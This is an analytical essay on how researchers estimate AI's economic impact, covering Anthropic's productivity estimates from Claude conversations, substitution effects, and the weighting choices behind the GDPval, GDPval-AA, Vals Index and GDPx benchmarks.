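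To test the index, Chopra and colleagues sorted states into three groups by their technology scores and again by how much people there use Claude. The two groupings agreed for 69 percent of states, compared with about a third expected by chance. This partly supports the technology figure but doesn't test the 11.7 percent. They say their method gives an upper bound, because it assumes that a skill AI shows in one occupation carries over to others. Elsewhere they call their results conservative, because the estimates count only tools already in production.

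A more basic limitation of the index as a measure of progress in AI is that it counts a tool regardless of how well the tool does the work. If a new model made every existing tool twice as reliable, the index wouldn't change, but a mediocre tool for a new skill would raise it.

Exposure is also easy to mistake for replacement. Chopra and colleagues estimate the share of work that AI could affect, and they say that their index doesn't predict job losses. Their method looks at whether AI tools exist, without comparing the tools' cost with workers' pay. Fortune (2025) nevertheless reported that AI could already take over tasks tied to 11.7 percent of the labour market at a competitive or lower cost. Applying Hulten's theorem requires both the share of work affected and the cost saving, which Chopra and colleagues don't estimate.

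### Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) tries to estimate how much time AI saves, using records of actual use. The company sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate two times for each: how long a professional would need without AI, and how long the user had spent with it. It took the median of each estimate for every O*NET task. Claude also estimated how many hours a week workers spend on each task, and the company used these hours to weight tasks within occupations. Programmers, for example, spend 23 percent of their time writing and maintaining code by this estimate. The company then weighted occupations by their wage bills and assumed no gain on any task that didn't appear in the sample.

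The tasks would have taken people 1.4 hours on average, at a labour cost of $55, and AI cut the time by about 80 percent. If the whole economy adopted current models over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percent a year. Multiplying this by labour's share of income gives extra TFP growth of about 1.1 percent a year, or about 11 percent over ten years. That is about 16 times Acemoglu's estimate of the TFP gain.

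Most of the gap between the two calculations comes from the size of the saving on each task rather than the share of work affected. Anthropic measures the gain on a task as the natural logarithm of the speed-up, so saving 80 percent of the time, which makes a task five times as fast, counts as 1.61. Acemoglu enters a labour saving of 27 percent as 0.27, about a sixth as much. Anthropic's total labour productivity gain of roughly 18 percent is what would result if 11 percent of paid time became five times as productive (0.11 × 1.61 ≈ 0.18). That affected share is a little over twice Acemoglu's 4.6 percent.

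The 80 percent time saving is probably too high for the conversations in the sample. It leaves out time people spend checking or finishing the work after they close the chat. Earlier randomised trials found savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and in one case a loss. The logarithm makes the result very sensitive to the size of the saving. If the saving on every task were 40 percent instead of 80, the 1.8 percent estimate would fall to about 0.6 percent.

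Anthropic checked Claude's estimates of how long work takes people without AI. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, the rank correlation between Claude's estimates and the actual times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. This is encouraging, given that Claude saw only a title and a short description. But the test covered only software and didn't check the estimates of time spent with AI.

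Weighting by wages also leaves the estimate skewed towards software. Software developers account for 19 percent of the estimated gain, although all computing occupations together earn less than 6 percent of US wages. Restaurants, construction and retail contribute little, mainly because few of their tasks appear in the conversations, and a task counted as having no gain adds nothing at any weight. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that people were using Claude for a wider range of tasks and that the average conversation involved slightly lower-paid work. As more tasks enter the records, this kind of estimate can rise even if the model hasn't improved.

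The company's January report revised the calculation with a larger sample of a million conversations and added a million records from business customers who connect Claude to their own software. Anthropic got 1.8 percentage points a year from each source. It then multiplied the time saved on each task by the share of attempts that succeeded, which lowered the estimate to 1.2 points for the conversations and 1.0 for the business records. The data come from November 2025, so they are weak evidence of how reliable current models are.

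### When tasks depend on each other

Hulten's theorem holds for small changes, and an 80 percent saving isn't small. Suppose a consultant's report requires both drafting and client meetings, and neither can replace the other. Each takes five hours, so drafting has half the weight. If AI cuts drafting to one hour, the report takes six hours instead of ten, and the consultant can produce 1.67 times as many reports in the same time.

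Drafting now takes up only a sixth of the time. If the next model cuts drafting time by another 80 percent, to 12 minutes, the total time for the report falls by only 13 percent, to 5.2 hours. Anyone who kept the old weight of one half would have predicted a 40 percent fall. Even with fully automated drafting, the five hours of meetings remain, so output can never more than double from its original level.

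How far the weights move depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. If the elasticity is zero, a report requires the two tasks in fixed proportions, as in the example. If it is one, the consultant does more drafting as drafting gets faster, so it still takes up half of the time. The table applies a standard formula to the same example.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after an 80% saving on drafting | Drafting's share of time afterwards | Limit on output if drafting takes no time |
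|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 times | 17% | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.91 times | 31% | 4 times |
| 1 | 2.24 times | 50% | none |

If AI saved only 1 percent of the drafting time, output would rise by about 0.5 percent in every row, so the theorem can ignore substitution when changes are small. When changes are large, holding the shares fixed assumes an elasticity of substitution of one. This overstates the gain if tasks are harder to substitute than that.

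Anthropic tested this in its January report. Its original calculation corresponds to an elasticity of one. With an elasticity of 0.5 between the tasks in each occupation, the estimate fell from 1.8 points a year to between 0.7 and 0.9. Allowing for failed attempts as well gave 0.8 for the conversations and 0.6 for the business records. The 0.5 is illustrative, and the calculation still adds up the gains of different occupations, so if architects finished their drawings in half the time while builders worked no faster, the estimate would include the architects' full gain.

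### What an hour's pay measures

Even if the shares did not change, wages would be an imperfect measure of the value of work. A wage reflects what the last hour an employer buys is worth to them, given how scarce the skill is now. Suppose a firm would pay $200 for its first hour of translation each day, $100 for the second, $40 for the third and $10 for the fourth. If translators charge $40 an hour, the firm buys three hours for $120 and gets work worth $340.

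The wage bill of $120 greatly understates what the firm would lose if all translation stopped. But if AI supplied seven more hours a day, valuing them at the current wage would overstate their value. It would give $280, while the firm would pay at most $10 an hour, or $70 in total. Wage-bill weights are therefore least reliable when AI makes a scarce skill abundant. They also give unpaid work no weight.

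### Why researchers still use fixed shares

Fixed shares let anyone check the calculation. In a passage from the draft that Marginal Revolution quotes, Acemoglu says the equation "disciplines any GDP and productivity effects from AI". Someone who expects a much larger gain has to argue that AI will affect more of the economy, save more on each task, or do something the equation leaves out, such as speeding up scientific research. Anthropic acknowledges that its estimate also omits the effects of faster innovation.

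In the estimates so far, assumptions about savings and affected work have also mattered more than the assumption of fixed shares. Different assumptions about savings and affected work make Anthropic's figure 16 times Acemoglu's, while changing the elasticity from 1 to 0.5 roughly halves it. Fixed shares could become the more important assumption as AI comes closer to doing some tasks at almost no cost. In the consultant's case, whether output can then double, quadruple or grow without limit depends on the elasticity.

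Researchers could avoid part of the problem by updating the shares with each generation of models, much as statistical offices update the weights in GDP. Drafting would then count for a half when the first model arrives and a sixth when the second does, which gives the right time saving at both steps. But improvements at work AI already does cheaply would count for less and less, a problem that Davidson's fixed 2020 weights avoid.

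## GDPval and the use of economic value to choose tasks

Researchers can also use wage data earlier, when they decide what to test. OpenAI did this for GDPval, which it released in September 2025. It used GDP and wages to choose the occupations in the test, but they don't affect how much each occupation counts in the published score.

### How OpenAI chose the occupations

*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, selects occupations in two steps. It first takes every sector that contributed more than 5 percent of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Nine qualified, from real estate at 13.8 percent to information at 5.4 percent, and together they produce about 76 percent of GDP. Within each sector, it then picks the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages, except in retail trade, which supplied only four. People in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion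 a year, a little over a quarter of all US wages.

Many occupations exist in several sectors, so GDPval assigns each one to the sector that employs the most people in that occupation. Some placements are odd. General and operations managers, who work in every kind of organisation, are in retail trade, and customer service representatives are in finance.

The total pay an occupation needed to make the list also varied widely by sector. Concierges made it with $1.8 billion, because that was the fifth-largest total among the digital occupations assigned to real estate. In professional services, an occupation with $100 billion would not have made the list. Education is not one of the nine sectors, and no teachers are on the list, despite their large total pay.

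To decide which occupations were mainly digital, the team gave GPT-4o each O*NET task and asked whether it was primarily manual or physical work (0) or primarily digital or knowledge work (1). The digital share of an occupation is

digital share = Σₜ πₜdₜ

where dₜ is the 0 or 1 for task t, and πₜ is the task's weight within the occupation. The weights come from O*NET's ratings of importance, relevance and frequency. An occupation needed a digital share of at least 60 percent.

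Some of these decisions were close, such as the one to include counter and rental clerks. GPT-4o labelled 10 of the occupation's 16 tasks as digital, which gave a weighted share of 63.9 percent. One of the 10 was advising customers on the use and care of merchandise. If GPT-4o had labelled that task as physical, the share would have been 57.3 percent, and the occupation would have been excluded.

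The weights made little difference here, since equal weights would have given 62.5 percent. The team divided each frequency rating by seven, the maximum, so a task done every hour gets a frequency score only seven times that of a task done once a year. Bouquet and Sheffi converted the same ratings into times per year, which makes the ratio about 2,000 to one.

The rule also defines "digital" broadly. As in Wang and colleagues' labelling, the prompt offered only two answers, so a conversation with a patient or a suspect could count as knowledge work. By this measure, registered nurses' work is 81 percent digital and police supervisors' is 76 percent. In *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), OpenAI calls the 60 percent threshold a starting point for the first version.

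### Building and grading the tasks

OpenAI recruited professionals to write tasks based on their own work. They had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the expert's finished work. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn written instructions and screenshots into a formatted guide to booking members' accommodation. Each task went through at least three human reviews.

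GDPval has 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total. OpenAI has released five per occupation, and its main results are for these 220. They involve 26 of O*NET's 41 general work activities, but only 208 of 1,470 O*NET tasks, or 14 percent. The benchmark therefore covers many kinds of activity but only a small part of what people in each job do.

For the main results, experts from the same occupation compare a model's work with the original expert's work, both unlabeled, and choose the better one or call a tie. A comparison takes more than an hour on average. Each model produced three outputs per task and three people graded each output, for 1,980 comparisons per model.

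The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The graders also often disagreed. If it counts as half an agreement when one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner, two experts judging the same output agreed 71 percent of the time. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts 66 percent of the time.

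The headline figure is the win-or-tie rate, which gives the model full credit for a tie. A model exactly as good as the experts would therefore score above 50 percent if there were any ties. For example, if graders called a tie in a fifth of comparisons and the model and the expert each won 40 percent, the model's win-or-tie rate would be 60 percent.

### Equal weights in the headline

The 220 tasks count equally, and each occupation has five of them, so each occupation has a capability weight of 1/44, or 2.3 percent. Concierges therefore count as much as general and operations managers, whereas weighting occupations by total pay would give the managers 265 times as much weight.

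| Occupation | Total pay | Share of the 44 occupations' pay | Weight in the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| General and operations managers | $477 billion | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Registered nurses | $323 billion | 10.8% | 2.3% |
| Software developers | $239 billion | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Editors | $8 billion | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Concierges | $2 billion | 0.1% | 2.3% |

The imbalance is also large for whole sectors. The five occupations in the information sector earn 1.2 percent of the total pay but make up 11.4 percent of the score. Patwardhan and colleagues break the win rates down by sector, occupation, file type and task length in their appendix, but they don't report a win rate weighted by wages, GDP or task value.

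GDPval has the data needed to weight its score by economic value. Each task has a dollar value, calculated by multiplying the expert's hours by the median hourly wage. Values for the 220 tasks range from $12.59 to $4,114.20, with a mean of $398 and a median of $175. If the score were weighted by dollar value, the most valuable task would make up 4.7 percent of it, about 327 times the share of the least valuable task.

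For the models tested in 2025, such a score would probably have been lower than the published one. Their win rates were highest on tasks under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Longer tasks tend to be worth more, because the time a task takes is one of the two factors used to calculate its value.

The dollar values depend heavily on whose task times are used. The median task takes five hours in OpenAI's data. Zeinali and colleagues used separately recorded expert times for the same benchmark, with a median of 2.34 hours. Using those times would roughly halve the value of a typical task.

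### The scores in 2025 and 2026

Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate in the first results, at 47.6 percent. The figures used in the cost analysis for OpenAI's models rose from 12.5 percent for GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, to 39 percent for GPT-5, released in summer 2025. In a 2026 conference poster, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues reported that several models had passed 50 percent and the best had reached about 74 percent.

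The top score rose 26 points within about a year, which is a large gain, but some of it may come from better presentation. OpenAI found that over half of the PDFs GPT-5 made contained stray black squares. A prompt telling the model to convert its files to images and inspect them removed the squares. This prompt and some changes to the software around the model together raised the win rate by 5 points. That gain is real, since a client would care about such errors, but it doesn't reflect better legal or financial judgement. Setting GPT-5 to reason for longer added as much as 6.1 points.

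Training aimed at the benchmark can also raise the score. OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see if it could do better on GDPval, and it did. The company hasn't published enough to separate the effects of targeted training, presentation and more general ability on later results.

### Why a GDPval-AA rating is not a win rate

Artificial Analysis runs the same 220 tasks under the name GDPval-AA, but reports the results as Elo ratings. It gives each model a command line and web access, then calculates the ratings from comparisons in which AI judges see the work of two models without knowing which is which. On the company's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page in late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 25 points, so the order of the three is uncertain.

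An Elo rating has meaning only in relation to other ratings on the same scale. Under the standard formula, the expected score of model A against model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Version 2.1 sets its scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1600. The leader is rated 266 points higher, so it should beat that model about 82 percent of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Its rating does not directly measure how often it would match a human professional. If every model improved by the same amount, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the ratings would not change.

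Ratings from different versions aren't comparable either. In the first version, GPT-5.2 led with 1428 and Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, version 2 anchored the scale to human professionals' work. Models could then in principle be compared with people, but with AI judges instead of OpenAI's experts. Version 2.1 uses a panel of judges and the DeepSeek anchor. The rise from 1428 to 1866 therefore reflects a new scale and new judges as well as better models.

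Within one version, the ratings can still show differences that a broad index misses. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the company's Intelligence Index, and tied for first place. On GDPval-AA version 2, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies that it would win only about 44 percent of comparisons between the two. GPT-6 Astra may have put less work into each document, since it took 24 turns per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 45. Whether the new model was an improvement depends on how much weight office work gets.

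### Reweighting the tasks by GDP and employment

Zeinali and colleagues' Joules-to-GDP study supplies the weights that GDPval's headline lacks. They point out that equal task counts reflect how OpenAI sampled the work, not the economic size of each sector. In their formula, the weight of occupation o in sector s is

wₒ = γₛ × Lₒ / Lₛ

where γₛ is the sector's share of the nine sectors' GDP, Lₒ is the number of people employed in the occupation, and Lₛ is the total number employed in the sector's tested occupations.

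These weights differ from both equal weights and wage weights, as four of the occupations show.

| Occupation | Equal weight | GDP and employment | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 2.3% | 3.2% | 8.0% |
| Lawyers | 2.3% | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Production supervisors | 2.3% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| Child, family and school social workers | 2.3% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

Social workers get more weight than software developers, although there are 380,000 social workers and 1.65 million developers, so each social worker counts about five times as much as each developer. This is because the formula assigns social workers to the government sector, which has a large share of GDP but employs few people in its five tested occupations. Real estate gets 18 percent of the total weight, although its five occupations earn 2 percent of the pay, because value added includes income from property.

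### Counting wages once

Zeinali and colleagues left wage bills out of the weights to avoid counting wages twice. That makes sense for results in dollars, but not for win rates, which contain no wages, so wage-bill weights would count wages only once. The GDP-based weights also don't fully remove double counting from the dollar results. A sector's GDP includes the wages it pays, so higher wages increase the sector's weight and then count again in the dollar values.

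The choice of weights makes almost no difference to the overall win-or-tie rate of GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. With all tasks weighted equally, it won or tied on 128 of 220, or 58.2 percent. Weighting by sector GDP and employment gives 58.0 percent, and weighting by the occupations' total pay gives 58.2 percent.

The close agreement is partly luck. The model succeeded on 80 percent of the tasks for general and operations managers but only 20 percent of those for registered nurses, so one of these large occupations raises the wage-weighted average and the other lowers it. Each percentage is also based on five tasks. If the model had failed one more of the managers' tasks, the wage-weighted rate would have dropped by 3.2 points and the equally weighted rate by less than half a point. A reliable wage-weighted rate would require many more tasks in the largest occupations.

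### How the ranking of work changes

Changing the measure has a much larger effect than changing the weights. Zeinali and colleagues group the occupations into 13 categories and report the win-or-tie rate, the dollar value net of AI costs, and the expert time saved, which is zero for a failed task. The table shows seven categories, with the rank among all 13 in brackets.

| Category | Win-or-tie rate | Net value per task | Hours saved per task |
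|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 96% (1) | $54 (8) | 2.9 (3) |
| Computer and mathematical | 80% (2) | $186 (2) | 2.6 (4) |
| Management | 79% (3) | $135 (3) | 2.4 (5) |
| Architecture and engineering | 69% (4) | $205 (1) | 3.9 (1) |
| Legal | 60% (tied 5) | $55 (7) | 0.6 (13) |
| Production | 40% (11) | $122 (4) | 3.4 (2) |
| Healthcare practitioners | 28% (13) | $44 (11) | 0.7 (11) |

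Personal care, which here means concierges and recreation workers, falls from first to eighth because of low pay. The personal care tasks the model did well would have taken an expert 3.4 hours on average but were worth only $58, or about $17 an hour. The computing tasks it did well would have taken an expert only slightly longer and were worth $235.

The model failed most of the factory supervisors' tasks, but the ones it did well would have taken an expert nine hours on average, which raises the time saved in the production category. Legal work ranks last for time saved because the tasks the model did well were short, at 1.3 hours, but it ranks in the middle for dollar value because lawyers are highly paid.

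Many of these ranks are uncertain. Production has only five tasks, and the 95 percent interval for its net value runs from a loss of $2 to a gain of $251. The reversals between pay and time are more reliable than the exact order because they follow from the wages and task lengths.

Results also depend on which human work the model is compared with. Zeinali and colleagues had a second set of reference work from experts who used AI. Under the study's weights, these experts took about 23 percent less time on average than unaided experts. GLM 5.2 matched their work only about half as often as it matched the unaided experts' work. As professionals adopt AI, a fixed comparison with unaided work will increasingly overstate what a model adds.

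Requiring consistent success lowers the value further. With one attempt per task, GLM 5.2 produced work worth $74 per task on average. The figure fell to $57 when the study gave credit only for tasks on which all four attempts succeeded.

### What a GDPval score can support

Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, suggest that benchmark designers state the strongest claim a score can support, by specifying the work activity, the test setting and the graded product. A GDPval score of 74 percent supports a claim like this: given clear instructions and the necessary files, the model produces a document or other file that experts rate at least as good as a colleague's about three times in four. The score doesn't mean that the model can do 74 percent of the job, or the whole job for 74 percent of workers.

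Patwardhan and colleagues note that GDPval contains no physical work and leaves out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. Each task is self-contained, and the model gets one attempt, with no chance to ask questions or revise a draft after feedback.

GDPval also tests how much the detailed instructions help, using prompts cut to 42 percent of their original length on average. The shorter prompts leave out details such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse with them, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. In many jobs, finding out what the client needs is a large part of the work, and the standard GDPval prompts already provide that information.

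GDPval's limits matter even more when people weight its scores by wages. Registered nurses earn $323 billion in total, but the benchmark tests only work that produces a file. Multiplying a model's nursing score by the full $323 billion would give it credit for bedside care, which GDPval doesn't test.

A win rate is also a poor guide to savings. GPT-5's running costs were 474 times lower than the cost of the experts' time, but somebody has to check its work. Patwardhan and colleagues model an expert who tries the AI once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

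expected cost = AI cost + review cost + (1 − win rate) × expert cost

An expert's own work costs $361 on average and a review costs $86. With GPT-5's win rate of 39 percent, the expected cost is about $307, so using the model reduces the cost by a factor of only 1.18. With a win rate of 74 percent and the other figures unchanged, the factor would be 2. Even a win rate of 100 percent would raise it only to about 4, because the review would still cost $86.

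This calculation assumes that every loss has to be redone and every win is safe to use, and neither is quite right. When other experts reviewed work on which GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the human version. They rated about 29 percent of it as bad or worse, including about 3 percent that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. One such mistake could cost far more than the task was worth, which neither the win-or-tie rate nor the dollar value takes into account.

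## The Vals Index, GDPx and the dispute over GDP shares

OpenAI used GDP to choose GDPval's occupations but not to calculate its headline score. The *Vals Index* (2026), from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, combines tests of finance, coding, legal and tax work and weights each sector by its share of US GDP. Vals AI presents the result as a single measure of AI's potential economic impact. In November 2026 SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, released a competing benchmark called GDPx and argued that GDP shares are the wrong basis for tracking the best models.

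### How the Vals Index is calculated

Vals AI averages the tests within each sector and then combines the sectors:

I = (8.0F + 5.6C + 1.2L + 0.5T) / 15.3

F, C, L and T are the average scores for finance, coding, legal and tax work. The multipliers are percentages of US GDP, taken from official figures for value added. They add up to 15.3, and dividing by that total makes the weights sum to one.

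| Sector | Industry whose GDP share it uses | Weight | Tests | Weight of each test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Finance and insurance | 52.3% | Finance Agent, Earnings Modeling Bench | 26.1% |
| Coding | Information | 36.6% | Terminal-Bench, Vibe Code Bench, Code Migration | 12.2% |
| Legal | Legal services | 7.8% | Legal Research Bench, Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 3.9% |
| Tax | Accounting and tax preparation | 3.3% | Tax Agent Bench | 3.3% |

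Finance and coding hold 89 percent of the index's weight. One extra point in finance adds as much to the index as 16 extra points in tax. The rest of the economy, including healthcare, manufacturing and government, makes up 84.7 percent of GDP but has no weight. Vals AI calls the scheme "a vast oversimplification" of how AI might affect the economy.

The tests match industries only loosely. Vals AI uses the information sector because it is the closest proxy for software work in the GDP figures, but that sector also includes film studios, broadcasters and phone companies. It excludes programmers who work for banks and hospitals, as well as firms that write software under contract, which official statistics count under professional services. Because the weights are based on value added, the profits of banks and insurers also raise the weight of finance, whether or not AI could help earn them.

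A category's influence on the ranking depends on how widely its scores vary, as well as on its weight. Among the top 15 models, for which Vals AI shows every test score, finance averages differ by less than 8 points and coding averages by 18. After weighting, finance can separate two of these models by at most 4 points on the index, and coding by almost 7. Coding therefore affects the order more than finance does, despite its smaller weight.

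### Two tests for all of finance and insurance

More than half of the index depends on two finance tests of analysts' work. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) has 927 questions of the kind an entry-level analyst might get about public companies' filings. One requires comparing inventory efficiency at Home Depot and Lowe's, and another requires judging whether Ralph Lauren could justify buying Capri, a rival fashion group, under stated assumptions. In the second test, Earnings Modeling Bench, AI systems build complex financial models in Excel.

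The focus on filings goes back to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*. The company recognised that finance involves many kinds of task and, after consulting experts at banks and hedge funds, chose one that nearly all financial analysts share. That is a sensible way to test analysts' work, but the weight of 8.0 represents everything that banks and insurers produce. Neither test involves approving a loan, settling an insurance claim, investigating a suspicious payment or dealing with a customer.

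The ranking of models can change a great deal even within analysts' work, although an AI that can analyze a company's accounts may well be good at assessing a loan application too. *DeepFinance* (Sonwalkar, 2026) tested models on 21 tasks from private equity and investment banking that take a professional 27.1 hours on average. Each task comes with about 19 files, and experts wrote an average of 84 grading criteria per task. Finance Agent's designers required every question to have a single unambiguous answer, whereas the DeepFinance tasks require models to choose between conflicting sources and make sound assumptions where the files leave gaps. Leading models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs, or found evidence that mattered to the decision but didn't act on it.

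OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best on DeepFinance, meeting 57.6 percent of the criteria. On November 19, it was 31st in Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*, with 60.4 percent. Part of this difference in rank may be noise, since DeepFinance's top four configurations are statistically indistinguishable. Part may also come from the software around the models, since Sonwalkar ran each model in the agent software made for it, while Vals AI gives every model in Finance Agent the same tools.

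The choice of test affects scores on the Vals Index. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scores 3.7 points lower than the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and about 2.3 of those points come from Finance Agent. Using a finance test closer to DeepFinance could shrink the gap without changing the GDP weights.

### The November scores with equal weights

On November 25, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 70.1, Google's Gemini 4 Neon was third with 69.2, and Meta's Muse Wonder Full was tenth with 64.7. The table shows how these models would score if the four sectors, or the eight tests, counted equally. Vals AI publishes the test scores and the index, but the sector averages and the last two rows are new calculations from those scores.

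| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon | Muse Wonder Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 73.4 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| Coding | 78.2 | 72.5 | 62.8 |
| Legal | 25.6 | 37.9 | 38.4 |
| Tax | 32.1 | 54.9 | 43.0 |
| **Published index** | **70.1** | **69.2** | **64.7** |
| Equal sector weights | 52.3 | 59.5 | 53.9 |
| Equal test weights | 58.1 | 61.7 | 56.3 |

With equal sector weights, Fable drops from first to eighth among the 15 models with full results. Neon leads it by 7 points, and Muse Wonder Full also passes it. Fable is the best of the 15 at both finance and coding, but it does badly on tax and scores only 5 percent on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which tests long legal tasks.

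Equal sector weights are hard to defend as a reflection of the economy. They give a quarter of the total to tax, which has one test and represents half a percent of GDP. Weighting the eight tests equally is no more neutral, because coding gets three eighths of the total for having three tests. With equal test weights, Fable finishes ahead of Muse Wonder Full but still behind Neon.

A much smaller change would also put Neon first instead of Fable. It would be enough for accounting and tax preparation to make up 1.1 percent of GDP instead of 0.5 percent, with nothing else changed. The 0.8-point gap between them is therefore weak evidence about which is more useful to the economy.

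The weights also affect the measured gain between two versions of a model. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 2.8 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the published index. With equal sector weights, the gain is 3.8 points, because the newer model improved most at legal work.

### How changes to the tests affect comparisons over time

Vals AI has changed the tests and the weights several times in 2026. In May it removed law from the index because scores on its legal test, CaseLaw, had saturated and no longer separated the models. It brought law back in August with two new tests and added tax in September.

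The earlier weights were rough dollar amounts. In a related index that includes education, Vals AI weights finance at 2.0 and coding at 1.4, based on contributions to GDP of about $2 trillion and $1.4 trillion. The main index appears to have used the same two weights, since they add up to 3.4, the number it divided by after law was removed. Before its removal, law had a weight of 0.3, or 8.1 percent of the total. Its share fell to zero in May, returned to 8.1 percent in August, and dropped to 7.8 percent when tax was added.

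Under these sets of weights, Fable's November scores would average 75.4 with only finance and coding, 71.3 with law restored, and 70.1 with tax added. Neon's average would fall from 72.5 to 69.7 and then to 69.2. Fable's headline score would therefore drop by about 5 points, and it would lose most of its lead, although neither model had changed.

Dropping a saturated test makes sense for a customer choosing between models, because a test they all do well on can't help with the choice. But if the goal is to measure progress, dropping the test removes a kind of work just when AI has become good at it. Suppose a model scores 95 on the legal test and 60 on everything else. With law at 8.1 percent of the weight, its total is 62.8. Dropping the legal test because models in general have mastered it lowers that total to 60.

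Changing the tests breaks the series in a similar way. In August Vals AI removed SWE-Bench Verified, a saturated test of fixing software bugs. In September it replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with version 4.0, and it warns that scores are lower because the new version is substantially harder. Of the tests in the index in early May, only Finance Agent, Terminal-Bench and Vibe Code Bench remain, all in newer versions.

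Scores can even change within days. Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks* put Neon second at its release in November, with 70.9 on the index and 93.7 on Vibe Code Bench, a test of building whole applications. By November 25 Neon was third with 69.2, and its Vibe Code Bench score had fallen to 80.2. The test makes up 12.2 percent of the index, so its 13.5-point drop accounts for the entire fall in the index. The current formula uses version 1.1 of the test, so the score probably fell because the test was revised rather than because Neon got worse.

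Other models' scores also changed. Vals AI's *The Public Standard for Real-World AI Benchmarks* (2026), dated November 16, listed Fable at 71.3, but its score was over a point lower nine days later. In early October, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* showed Gemini 4 Argon 1.9 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5. By November 25, Sonnet was ahead by 2.1 points.

Comparing models fairly over time requires scoring old and new ones on the same version of the index. Vals AI's progress chart appears to do this by plotting current scores against the models' release dates, but it goes back only to July 2026. To build a longer series, the company could run a few models on both the old and new versions whenever it changes the index, then use the difference in their scores to link the two.

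### SemiAnalysis's argument for GDPx

SemiAnalysis objects to using GDP shares at all, so better tests would not resolve its objection. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) predict that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come mainly from sectors where the most capable models earn a high return, instead of spreading through the whole economy. They conclude that building a general benchmark from GDP shares or from O*NET's list of occupations is "a mistake". They say researchers should track the progress of the best models by testing the fields where those models will have the most impact.

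GDPx covers 11 such fields: chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, hardware design, materials science, software engineering, AI alignment and recursive self-improvement (using AI to develop better AI). It leaves out government, real estate and insurance by design. The fields count equally, at 9.1 percent each.

The dispute is partly about price. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) points out that many tasks already can't justify the cost of a model like Claude Fable 5.2. In the Vals results, Fable costs $17.94 per test, while Meta's small Muse Ember costs 15 cents and scores 58.1, only 12 points lower. A business whose documents are simple, or easy to correct, has little reason to pay about 120 times as much, so it may not benefit from improvements in the top models, however large its sector is.

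There is some evidence that revenue has been concentrated so far. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* credits coding and agentic tasks with taking Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion. But the claim about the first trillion is a forecast, which Kan and colleagues offer as a belief. A trillion dollars is only about 1 percent of world GDP, so revenue could be highly concentrated up to that point and then spread as prices fall.

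Kan and colleagues have a reason for choosing fields where strong models are especially useful, but the forecast doesn't support weighting those fields equally either. If coding brings in most of the money, a benchmark weighted by revenue would give software engineering far more than one eleventh of the total, and materials science far less. Including alignment is hard to justify by revenue at all, because few customers pay for it directly.

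GPT-6.2 Astra leads GDPx, although Kan and colleagues describe it as bad at software engineering. It might not lead if the weights followed revenue.

### What lowers GDPx scores

At launch, SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* had 206 tasks from 14 specialist partners, about 19 per field. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12.0 percent. Kan and colleagues see this difficulty as the benchmark's main strength because it leaves room to measure future models. They call Terminal-Bench 4.0 saturated, although the best score in the Vals results is 65 percent.

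By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3 percent on the new benchmark, about twice the 9.6 percent that GPT-6 Astra had scored at launch. Small differences mean little, however, because one solved task in a field of average size adds about half a point to the total. The 0.8-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon amounts to less than two such tasks.

Almost every model scored zero in finance and law at launch. These fields normally use pass-or-fail grading, which gives no credit for a partly correct answer. The two fields hold 18 percent of the weight, but as long as every model scores zero in them, they lower the overall scores without affecting the ranking. A model with an overall score of 12.0 and zeros in finance and law averages 14.7 in the other nine fields.

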